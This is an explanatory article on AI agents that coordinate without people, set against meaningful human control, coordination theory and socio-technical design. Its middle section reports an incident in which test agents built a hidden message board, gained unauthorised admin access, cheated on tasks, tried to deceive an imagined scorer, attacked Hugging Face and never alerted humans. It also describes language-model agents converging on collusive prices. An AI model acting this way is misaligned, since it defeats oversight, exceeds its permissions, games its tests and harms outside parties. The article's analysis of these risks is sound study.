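# Human control, explanation and participation when AI systems work only with each other

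## What AI-only collaboration is

AI-only collaboration is work in which AI agents divide tasks, exchange information and settle on a joint result without a person taking part in their exchange. One person may order the work and another may receive it, and an organisation can still have someone approve the result. The central question is what that person's involvement must include for the approval to be more than a formality. The subject draws on older debates about the control of automated systems, the explanation of their outputs, responsibility for outcomes to which many parties contributed, and the value of taking part in a decision.

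### Agents and the links between them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent plans, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A language model produces the plan. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as opening a file or sending a query, and turns the results back into text. A model that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

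A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents whose actions depend on one another through messages, shared files or shared resources. Two agents that edit the same calendar form such a system even if they never exchange a message, because one agent's edits change what the other finds there. The agents can also be copies of the same design run by one operator, since each copy works from its own context as a separate agent.

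Words like "plan", "judge" and "collaborate" come from human work. Reid and colleagues caution that, applied to agents, these words describe outputs and imply nothing about understanding or intent. An agent "plans", for example, when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning. Likewise, "collaboration" here means only that the outputs of several agents combine into one result.

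### A housing office with four agents

In a hypothetical example, a city housing office receives 400 emergency applications a day. Three assessor agents, each from a different supplier, judge every case. A fourth agent combines their judgements and allocates the available places. The daily list takes effect when one official signs it.

The fourth agent is what developers call an orchestrator, or coordinating agent. Its goal, set by the city, is to give today's free places to the applicants who need them most. It splits the work into separate assessments, one per applicant per assessor, which makes 1,200 a day. For each assessment, it sends the application, the attached documents and a form for entering an urgency level from one to five and a short reason. It collects the answers, repeats any request that failed, and then has to deal with disagreement among the assessors.

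Suppose a mother of two submits an eviction notice and a letter from her sister. Two assessors return urgency level five, but the third reads the letter as the offer of a room and returns level two. The fourth agent could take the majority answer, which is five, or the average, which is four. It could also send the file back to the third assessor with the other two's reasons and ask for a second answer, or read the file itself and overrule all three. If the last room that day goes to a level-five case, the choice of method decides whether the family gets it. The designers make this small housing policy decision in advance unless they leave the method to the fourth agent.

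*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) takes the terms psychologists use for such structures in human teams and applies them to teams that include AI. The three assessors' interdependence is at first "pooled", meaning that each contributes to the result without interacting with the others. All communication runs through the fourth agent, a pattern called hub-and-wheel. This changes in a second round, when the third assessor receives the reasons of the other two. Its agreement is then weaker evidence that they were right, because it no longer comes from a separate reading of the file.

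Even in the first round, the city's three suppliers may be less independent than they appear, since they could all be renting the same model. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren points out that one company may supply the underlying model, another may build the agent on top of it, and a third may deploy the agent. Nugteren is mainly concerned with exchanges that cross the boundaries between providers, where no single actor sees the whole. The applicant sees least, because she deals with one web page and has no sign that four agents are behind it.

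### What it is not

Hughes and Habli define a human-AI team broadly, as at least one human and at least one AI system working interdependently towards a shared goal. The housing office would have such a team if a caseworker telephoned the sister, learned that she lives in a single room, and told the agents before they settled the case. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers into five quite different types of team, with tasks ranging from face recognition at a building's entrance to aerial reconnaissance, and they doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. There is even more reason to doubt that those findings carry over to an arrangement with no human member.

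The line can also move while an organisation keeps the same staff and software. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No ‘AI’ in ‘TEAM’! Or is there?*, argue that an AI system can count as a team member without any human-like understanding of the goal, because its contributions complement those of people. They expect AI to take on coordination tasks so that people have time for strategy and creative work. Each transfer removes a reason for the person to be in the exchange. A person who stays may also do less. Richter and Schwabe cite a brainstorming study in which participants with a digital assistant contributed less than people do in traditional meetings.

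Ordinary automation also runs without people. A payroll program collects hours from one database, calculates wages and sends instructions to a bank, but a programmer has specified every step. An agent built on a language model can handle material that no one listed beforehand, such as a letter from a sister, for which the housing office has no rule. This is a difference of degree. Reid and colleagues note that rule-based systems and chess engines also have loops, and say that what is new is the agents' general-purpose abilities. Problems caused by interaction between programs also predate these agents. Nugteren recalls the Flash Crash of May 2010, when a single sell order set off reactions across many trading programs and nearly $1 trillion of market value temporarily disappeared, although no individual program had malfunctioned.

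One agent working alone could process all 400 applications without a person, and it would leave one record to read and one supplier to question. Several agents together can also behave in ways that none of them shows separately. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) that paired two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The pair produced software with security holes in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for the models on their own. The experimenters were studying adversaries who combine models on purpose, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong in honest use. The result still matters for the city's purchasing, because good test results from each of the three suppliers for its own assessor would not show how the four agents perform together.

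### In, on and out of the loop

People who design or regulate automated systems use three phrases to describe a person's role in a process. A person is in the loop when the process stops and waits for her to act. She is on the loop when the process runs without waiting but she watches it and can step in. She is out of the loop when the process runs and takes effect without any chance for her to approve or interrupt it. With AI agents, engineers can build the person's role into the harness, which may hold an action at a checkpoint until a person approves it.

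These phrases mean little unless the speaker specifies which loop they are describing. The housing official is out of the loop in which the agents assess, query and rank, but she is in the loop that turns their list into an allocation, because the allocation isn't binding until she signs the list. If the office replaced her signature with a live display and a stop button, she would be on that second loop, and if allocations went straight to the hostels overnight, she would be out of it. "Human in the loop" describes only her position, so a supplier could truthfully use the phrase to advertise the present arrangement even if she lacked the time, knowledge or power to change anything on the list, or if her position didn't meet the further conditions that philosophers set for meaningful human control.

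People outside the exchange can still have a part in the matter. The city council decided what counts as an emergency. The housing department chose the suppliers and runs the system. Someone picked the method for settling disagreements, or neglected to. The mother of two sends no message to any agent after her application, but she has to live with the result. Reid and colleagues hold that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the process it carries out and the limits placed on it. That requirement applies whether or not people are in the loop.

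Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, thinks the usual picture of one person at one screen is too narrow. He also wants to keep "the organization in the loop", meaning that specialists interpret AI output together, adapt how they work and revise the rules as they learn. At the housing office, this might be a weekly meeting where caseworkers review the split decisions and change the instructions to the assessors. They would not approve individual allocations there, but their changes could alter more allocations than the daily signature does.

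### The lesson from the coal mines

Herrmann builds on the idea of a socio-technical system: people, rules and machines that produce an outcome together, so that no one can understand or design any of them well in isolation. The idea comes from a 1951 study of the "longwall" method of British coal mining by Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Under the older "hand-got" method, small groups each worked a stretch of the coal face, led themselves and knew the whole cycle of the work. According to *The Designers’ Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund, Johansson and Lööw, 2024), the longwall method spread 40 to 50 men along a much longer face over three shifts. Each man had a specific task, and nobody could see the entire operation.

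Later summaries disagree about how this affected output. Lund and colleagues write that productivity fell, while Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode on the 1951 article, says the method increased efficiency but led to low morale, infighting and blame. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that productivity across the industry had not risen in step with mechanisation. He wrote that managers had divided the work into one-man-one-task roles and moved coordination from the group to supervision, which became coercive.

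Trist and Bamforth had also seen an alternative in Yorkshire's Haighmoor seam, where groups of miners working with newer methods swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with little supervision. Absenteeism was low and productivity high. The regional coal board feared the loss of managerial power and objected to any mention of the seam, so the 1951 article dealt with conventional longwall working. Trist later found firmer evidence in Durham, where self-managing groups worked a conventional longwall face. Their output was 25 percent higher than on a comparison face with similar conditions, equipment and personnel, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half. This is only one comparison, reported by Trist, who had spent his career on the idea. Still, it showed different results when the work was organised differently with the same machinery.

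The housing office resembles the longwall more than the Haighmoor. Each assessor receives one file and one task, coordination happens elsewhere, and the official at the end sees a list. In the mine, coordination passed to human supervisors, whom the miners could at least argue with. Around 1960 Trist's colleagues studied chemical plants and power stations and found workers who stood outside the process, adjusting, interpreting and monitoring it. Trist described such a worker as the manager of a work system, who needed conceptual skill more than manual skill. The official could have a job of that kind, or she could only sign the list. Which she does depends on how the city designs her work, not on how accurate the agents are.

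### How common such systems are

Arrangements like the housing office were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Organisations had many agents but seldom connected them. The main exception was programming, where commercial tools start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Assistants serving different employees also interacted by accident in shared documents and calendars. In customer service, a router agent might pass a query to a specialist agent, but often only one agent was active at a time and the specialist received the full context with the query. Reid and colleagues knew of no organisation that had deliberately linked agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

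Reid and colleagues base these findings on conversations, thank ten people by name, and acknowledge that the findings are a snapshot of a fast-moving market. Nugteren describes more activity, with companies already scaling up multi-agent deployment and many everyday AI products coordinating several agents internally. The two accounts are compatible, because a customer who buys one product may be running several agents without noticing, all under one provider's control. A customer who connects agents from three suppliers and lets them rank people in need is well ahead of the practice that Reid and colleagues found. However, they did find some firms using one component of the office, agents that turn submitted documents into structured information.

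Suppose the mother of two ends the day without a place. Who controlled that outcome, when the council set the criteria, the fourth agent settled the disagreement and the official signed? Who can explain it to the mother if each supplier can see only what its own agent did? Who is responsible if it was wrong? And what did the official's involvement add if the list would have been the same without her?

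## Delegating coordination as well as tasks

At the housing office, the three assessor agents carry out tasks and the fourth agent coordinates the assessors. A city can hand over both task work and coordination in one purchase and think of it all as automated casework. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences for AI agents in everyday life and work, did distinguish between the two. They judged separately how much work an AI should carry out, how much leadership it should hold and where authority over consequential decisions should stay.

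### What a coordinator settles

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. A dependency exists where one activity affects whether or how another can proceed, and without one there is nothing to coordinate. The housing office has several dependencies. The applicants compete for the same few rooms. Allocation can't start until the assessments finish. The assessors also have to answer in a form that the fourth agent can use, which is why they use a scale from one to five.

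Malone and Crowston list alternative ways to manage each kind of dependency. People who share a scarce resource can go in order of arrival, follow a priority order, receive budgets, leave the decision to a manager or bid against each other. An engineer scheduling computer jobs can choose among such methods by cost and speed. When 400 people apply for a handful of rooms, the choice of method also determines who gets housed.

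The list of coordination processes also includes "goal selection", the choice of what the work is for. An earlier paper, *What is Coordination Theory* (Malone and Crowston, 1990), offered both a broad and a narrow definition of coordination. The broad one, working together harmoniously, includes identifying goals. The narrow one covers only managing interdependencies between activities that serve a goal, so the goal is already set when coordination begins. Under the broad definition, delegating coordination means delegating the choice of goals, but only because of how the word is defined. The more interesting claim is that even coordination in the narrow sense changes what the work is for.

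The argument for that claim has two premises: a coordinator decides who acts, what counts as done and whose objections count, and these decisions partly determine the aims of the work. If both are true, an organisation that delegates coordination also delegates some of the choice of aims, whether or not it meant to.

The premise about the coordinator's powers follows closely from the definitions. The 1990 paper lists assigning activities to actors as a component of coordination, and managing a prerequisite requires some test of whether the earlier step is finished. Coordination also includes handling objections, because Malone and Crowston count political processes for settling differences between people with conflicting interests as ways of managing dependencies.

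For example, suppose 30 applications arrive one day without proof of income. The fourth agent can treat them as unfinished and leave them out of the ranking, or rank them on what they contain. The city asked for places to go to the applicants who need them most. If the agent leaves out the incomplete files, places go to the neediest applicants with complete papers, and a woman who fled her flat without her documents falls behind. A choice about when a step was complete would then have replaced the city's aim with one the council never voted for.

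A critic can answer that the aim is unchanged and the agent has merely carried it out badly, as a clerk might when filling a gap in her instructions. This is partly right, because how much choice passes to the coordinator depends on how much the instructions leave open. If the council writes a rule for missing papers, it takes that part of the choice back. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) relies on a similar division. Törnberg borrows the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules about who holds authority, rules for collective decisions and rules for everyday operations. In his view, people must keep authority over collective purposes and acceptable risks, and agents may decide how to pursue those purposes within these limits. But it is hard to recognise which everyday rules also settle questions of purpose. A rule about incomplete files, for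 example, can look like office routine even though it affects which applicants are rejected.

### Markets and bureaucracies

Markets and bureaucracies coordinated the work of millions of people long before AI agents existed, often without anyone choosing the overall result. Malone and Crowston describe how independent buyers and sellers, each dealing locally, can allocate resources coherently with no central controller. In the 1990 paper they add that when economists ask how well a market serves consumers, that goal comes from the economists as observers, and the participants need not share it. On this view, the argument about delegation would count equally against markets and bureaucracies, and because societies have lived for centuries with coordination that no one steers, they have little reason to worry when software does the coordinating.

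One reply is that markets and bureaucracies are made up of people, who can refuse. A landlord can turn down an offer, and a clerk can decline to sign an order she thinks unlawful. They also know roughly what the institution is for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an AI system that replaces a human worker may optimise its assigned task without regard to the group's higher-level goals, which the worker would have kept in mind without being told. A caseworker who saw every applicant without papers fall to the bottom of the list would probably ask whether anyone had intended that.

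The reply has limits, since many officials have carried out orders they thought wrong, and an AI agent can also refuse an order. Officials and agents differ more in where they can take an objection. A clerk can go to her superior, a union, a court or a newspaper, and she has to live in the city whose rules she applies. Whether agents have any comparable route depends on their design and training.

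### Designed orchestration and exchange between owners

Coordination among agents can arise in three ways. In designed orchestration, one organisation sets up the arrangement and picks the coordinator, as the city did. In exchange between organisations, agents with different owners deal with one another, and no single owner sets the overall rules. Coordination can also arise among agents that nobody meant to connect.

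The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a case of designed orchestration, the Software Factory of the company StrongDM. Agents there write and test software under rules that bar people from writing or reviewing the code, though people still decide what to build. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites a far larger run, in which, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, roughly 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees an advantage in having one agent, under human direction, track the project and direct the others, because independent agents spend part of their effort organising themselves. Organising themselves can also give the group commitments and goals beyond the tasks that users assigned, including keeping the group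 going.

Malone and Crowston describe a bidding scheme for exchange between owners, which the computer scientists Smith and Davis formalised in 1981. A client announces a job and the qualifications it requires, suppliers decide whether to bid, and the client awards the job to one of them. Suppose the city's fourth agent announced that it needed a room for a mother and two children tonight, and the agents of several hostel companies bid for the booking. One bid requires identity papers at the door and another requires a minimum stay of three nights. Each condition makes sense to the company that set it, but together they could make families without papers wait longest, a policy that neither the council nor any hostel adopted.

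In Malone's formal models of such arrangements, centralised schemes took less effort to coordinate than decentralised markets but were more vulnerable when a component failed. The models don't cover who has authority over the arrangement itself. Sunehag argues that developers should train agents to leave that authority with their users, even when other agents try to redirect them. By this standard, the city's agent could accept a hostel's bid but would have to refer a proposal for a joint waiting list to the housing department. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found little deliberate linking of agents even inside single organisations, so exchange between organisations is probably still proposed more than it is practised.

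### A message board that nobody planned

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides much fuller evidence on unplanned coordination. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym. It started tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment meant to be isolated from the others. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. By July 13 they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website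 hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of these agents could not complete their task as instructed because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among these 198. In the first message on the main board, on the evening of July 8, an agent asked for help with one of them. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

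The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. In their messages and reasoning, however, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject such answers. OpenAI had installed no such check. The agents used their large joint projects on the board to try to deceive this imagined scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

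The incident partly supports the premise that coordination helps to determine aims. OpenAI had delegated no coordination to these agents, so it is not a case of delegation that went wrong. Many agents had started to look for ways to cheat before they found the board, but contact with the others widened their aims. Agents that had been trying to pass their own tests began working on a method that would serve all of them, sometimes at the expense of their own results. Törnberg, who opens with the same incident, distinguishes what a group of agents can accomplish from whether its activity stays directed at purposes that people have set. In July the agents became able to accomplish more as a group, but their activity did not stay directed at those purposes.

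One agent became a central organiser. It had the same task as the agent that founded the board and a much larger remaining budget for computation, and it took over a file of the founder's findings. The investigators estimate that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Recipients often passed parts of the work on, and of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received an assignment that led back to this organiser. Most assignments still came from elsewhere, whereas every message at the housing office passes through the fourth agent. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned their peers separate parts of it.

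The organiser also helped decide whose task could fail. Some experiments would give the group information about the scorer but were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it with the words "please honor commit", and the first agent appears to have gone ahead.

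Yet most agents seem to have joined the attack without an order. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives in the records of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 records, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers in 21. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the classification in detail. Malone and Crowston describe something similar among people, who may notice that what they already do could serve a new common goal with small additions. They also wrote that a programmer completely controls the incentives of a program module, which was a fair description of software in 1994 but doesn't fit the agents of July 2026.

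### Holds, vetoes and refusals

The agents developed conventions for objecting to one another. A "hold" was a request to leave something alone for now, a "veto" opposed a proposed step, and an "owner" was in charge of a shared item. In one episode, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy, but the convention allowed only the owner to write there. In its reasoning, the teammate referred to how the group had handled an earlier case. It announced a countdown, received no veto and put its copy in place. The owner posted its thanks when it returned.

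Other episodes went less smoothly. One agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and proceeded when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. The agents also had to deal with impersonation because anyone on the board could post under any name, and at least 19 adopted digital signatures. Sunehag describes this kind of organisational work, in which a group spends effort on keeping itself in order. These conventions gave weight to objections from other agents on the board but gave no say to Hugging Face or the staff who ran the test.

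Of 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack, over 90 percent joined in. A few agents showed restraint. One described the activity against Hugging Face as malicious in its reasoning and took no part. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but did not, though it continued with other parts of the intrusion. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access.

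No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched roughly 1,300 records, relying largely on AI agents, and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. These agents either treated reporting as outside their task or found no obvious route and looked no further. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority. Agents did refuse, and one veto stopped a plan, but no refusal was reported outside the group. In a bureaucracy of 1,200 people with the same doubts, someone would very likely have told an outsider. An organisation could give its agents a channel for such reports and train them to use it, so the July records don't show what agents can do in general.

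OpenAI calls the episode an outlier that arose from impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. It had also switched off safeguards that its products use, to measure the models' full abilities. In a later test, the company found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the ChatGPT production setup. This is a reason not to treat the participation rate as a forecast for ordinary products. However, the result is OpenAI's own, and it concerns break-ins, so it is little evidence of how often agents start to organise themselves.

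### What staff noticed beforehand

In May, weeks before the attack, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in files on the same software service. Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent taking part in this exchange and also saw agents reach the internet without permission.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued until its volume brought the service down late on July 4. A new investigation found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the weak points it had found and moved to a fresh installation, which erased the messages.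 The tests resumed on July 7, and a day later agents were leaving messages again.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not at that time know of the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the June alert and the May observation among the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Even without hindsight, the responders on June 27 knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had planned, and they were in a position to recommend a stop. The July repairs fixed particular weaknesses in the software but left in place a model that had learned to look for other agents and work with them.

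OpenAI traces that behaviour to its own training. It explained in a separate account that its agents are meant to remain isolated in most settings, but for some runs it enables features that let a model delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. The technical report suggests that models trained with this official tool generalised from it and, in rare cases, began to improvise channels where they had no such tool. Training then reinforced the practice.

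The attack ended before OpenAI knew of it. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

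### High prices without an agreement

Programs can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. Each program set a price, observed the result and adjusted by trial and error over a very large number of rounds. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate, but they typically ended up charging well above the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. When the experimenters made one program cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price, so undercutting was unprofitable.

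The long learning period gave reason to doubt that this would happen in a real market, but that doubt is weaker for language models, which come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices in a similar simulation. The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. Both experiments simulate markets with few sellers, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is in actual shops.

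Here no coordinator assigns work or rules on objections, yet the outcome looks as if the sellers had agreed on it. The case also weakens the argument that people in a market can refuse a deal. A customer can leave one expensive shop, but that helps her little if the agents of all the nearby shops have arrived at the same price.

Competition law is difficult to apply to this outcome because it generally depends on contact between firms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American provision on cartels, covers only agreements, while its European counterpart also covers "concerted practices". Firms that only observe each other's prices and adapt to them normally break neither rule. New legislation has concentrated on software that competitors share. A California law in force since January 2026 addresses pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data.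 It applies where their use is part of a conspiracy, or where someone coerces a business into adopting the recommended price. It does not appear to cover two shops whose separate agents learn to keep prices high without any contact between the owners.

### Moltbook and the hidden human hand

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that resembles the discussion forum Reddit, opened in January 2026. Only agents were supposed to post, while people could read, but it was doubtful whether people had really stayed out. Some posts, including those in which agents seemed to found a religion, attracted wide attention as signs of a society of machines. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found an exposed database that linked some 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people. They also found that the site had no way to check whether a post came from an agent or from a person using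 a script.

An exchange is AI-only if no person takes part while it is going on. Having people behind the accounts doesn't rule this out, since every agent has an owner who set it up, and the housing office's agents also work from instructions that people wrote. An owner who gives an agent a personality in the morning and leaves it to post all day isn't taking part, but one who dictates a reply word for word is, under the agent's name. An owner who reads a thread and tells her agent to be more provocative in its next post falls between these cases. She has also joined the exchange, because she based her instruction on what the others wrote and it affected what they read next.

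On this test, a thread can be AI-only in some stretches and not in others, and a reader of the public posts can't tell which are which. The July records were better evidence on this point because Wijk and colleagues could trace messages to the agents that wrote them and read the agents' reasoning alongside them.

The same thing could happen at the housing office. Suppose an engineer at one supplier sees the morning's ranking and quietly changes her assessor's instructions before the afternoon files arrive. A person has then influenced the day's list, so the work is no longer strictly AI-only. But the city didn't give her that role, the official who signs the list doesn't know about her, and the mother of two has no way to object to the change.

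## Meaningful human control

The engineer who quietly changes her assessor's instructions influences the day's list, but it would be odd to say that she controls it, because she can't predict what the other three agents will do with her assessor's new answers. People who debate what control requires beyond influence mostly use the term "meaningful human control".

### A phrase from the weapons debate

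The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the political debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once launched. Critics argued that machines could not draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between civilians and fighters. They also argued that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, and that there might be no one to hold responsible for an unlawful killing. The demand for meaningful human control covered all these worries and won wide support, although nobody had defined it exactly. Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have still not produced a binding treaty, and the convention's next review conference is due in November 2026.

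*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, aims to supply the missing theory. It begins with weapons but extends its account to self-driving cars and to automated decisions based on machine learning, so it also covers a housing office that makes decisions this way.

### Guidance control

Their starting point is *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked how a person can be morally responsible for an action if earlier causes explain everything she does. Fischer and Ravizza answered that she needs "guidance control" over the action. This kind of control has two parts.

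One condition is that the process behind a person's decision must be moderately responsive to reasons. It must let the person recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. If a man with agoraphobia sees someone in trouble in the street and knows that he ought to help but can't leave the house, his process fails this condition because it doesn't let him act on the reason he recognises.

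The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of this, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her own process, so she can't blame it for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well, but the process isn't her own because someone else put it there.

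Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to processes that extend beyond one person's head. They treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two parts of guidance control into tracking and tracing, two conditions that are both necessary for meaningful human control.

### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, however many layers of software or machinery separate a person from the final effect.

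The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. Suppose a tennis fan watching a Wimbledon final on television leaves the room at match point. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. He comes back, sees the favourite win and turns off the television. The favourite later wins this year's match too, so the fan's belief is true and he has grounds for it. But he would have believed the same thing if the favourite had lost, so he doesn't know who won.

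An output can be correct by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. Someone then noticed that it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore means asking what the system would do if the relevant facts or people's reasons were different. No system passes in every conceivable case, so someone has to set a threshold that suits the purpose.

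The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

In a military example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails because no single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

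A system that meets both conditions can still be used to do wrong. A commander may launch an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, using a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that she is culpable because she has meaningful control.

### Why presence is neither required nor enough

On this account, a person in the loop may have no meaningful control. She may be able to influence one part of a process but not the more morally important part, or she may know too little to use the influence she has. The standard example is an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that human presence alone does not amount to oversight.

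Control also does not require anyone to be present at the moment of action. Some critics of autonomous weapons say a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that a commander can keep control without an operator at that stage if she follows a proper procedure for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the reply in principle, since control can work at a distance and through technology. However, they doubt that following today's procedures would be enough, because a commander would have to judge, for example, how easily an enemy could tamper with the software and whether her staff could switch the weapon off at once.

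Whether the city controls its housing allocations therefore depends on what the list responds to and on who understands how the agents produce it, not on whether the housing official is at her desk.

### A fault in the exchange

Suppose some applicants write in a language other than the city's. Each assessor occasionally misreads such a letter, but the three seldom misread the same one, so each does well in its supplier's tests. Two families in equal need apply on the same day. The family that writes in the city's language receives three fives, while the other receives two fives and a two because the third assessor mistakes a cousin's apology for an offer of a room.

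When the three assessors disagree on a file, the fourth agent sends it back to all of them with each other's reasons. Each assessor then moves its answer one level towards the others, so the second family's new answers are four, four and three. The majority is now four, and the rooms run out among the families rated five. If the fourth agent had taken the majority of the first answers, the second family would have kept its five.

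No agent has malfunctioned, and adjusting an answer in light of another reading is sensible enough. But if the second family had had the same need and a letter in the city's language, it would have had three fives when competing for a room. In such cases the list tracks language, much as the image classifier tracked snow. The four assessors could each pass a tracking test alone but fail it together, at least if the city sets the strict threshold that emergency housing seems to require.

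Tracing is also in doubt because, as with the programmers and commanders, no one both has the necessary knowledge and accepts responsibility. Engineers at each supplier know how their own assessor handles foreign-language letters, but not that the fourth agent passes its mistakes on to two others. A project manager in the housing department chose the second reading and expects complaints to reach her, but she has never heard of the misreadings. The official who signs the list knows least.

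### Four properties for designers

Engineers get little guidance from tracking and tracing on what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) derived four properties from them that are more concrete. They consider all four necessary for meaningful human control, but not sufficient even together, and a system can have each to a greater or lesser degree. Their examples are an automated car and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

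The system must have an explicit "moral operational design domain", and its AI agents must stay within it. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can drive. A moral domain also specifies where and how the system ought to operate. The city could include a rule that an applicant's language must not affect her chances. Even if no agent lowers a rating because of language, the finished list could still break that rule, so the city would have to check the list as well as the agents.

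People and AI agents must also have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context, including one another's abilities and limits. For example, an employer, a job applicant and a scoring program need to use "teamwork" in the same sense. The housing official reads a four as a less urgent case than a five, but a four on her list can also mean that the assessors read a letter differently and compromised. The designers could easily fix this by marking such cases.

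The people responsible for a system must have the ability and authority to control it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. A manager with the final say over hiring loses the ability to use that authority if she merely signs off on the program's recommendations. The official is in a similar position, because she may reject the list but nothing on it suggests that the second family belongs higher. The system would fail this requirement just as badly if a single agent had written the list.

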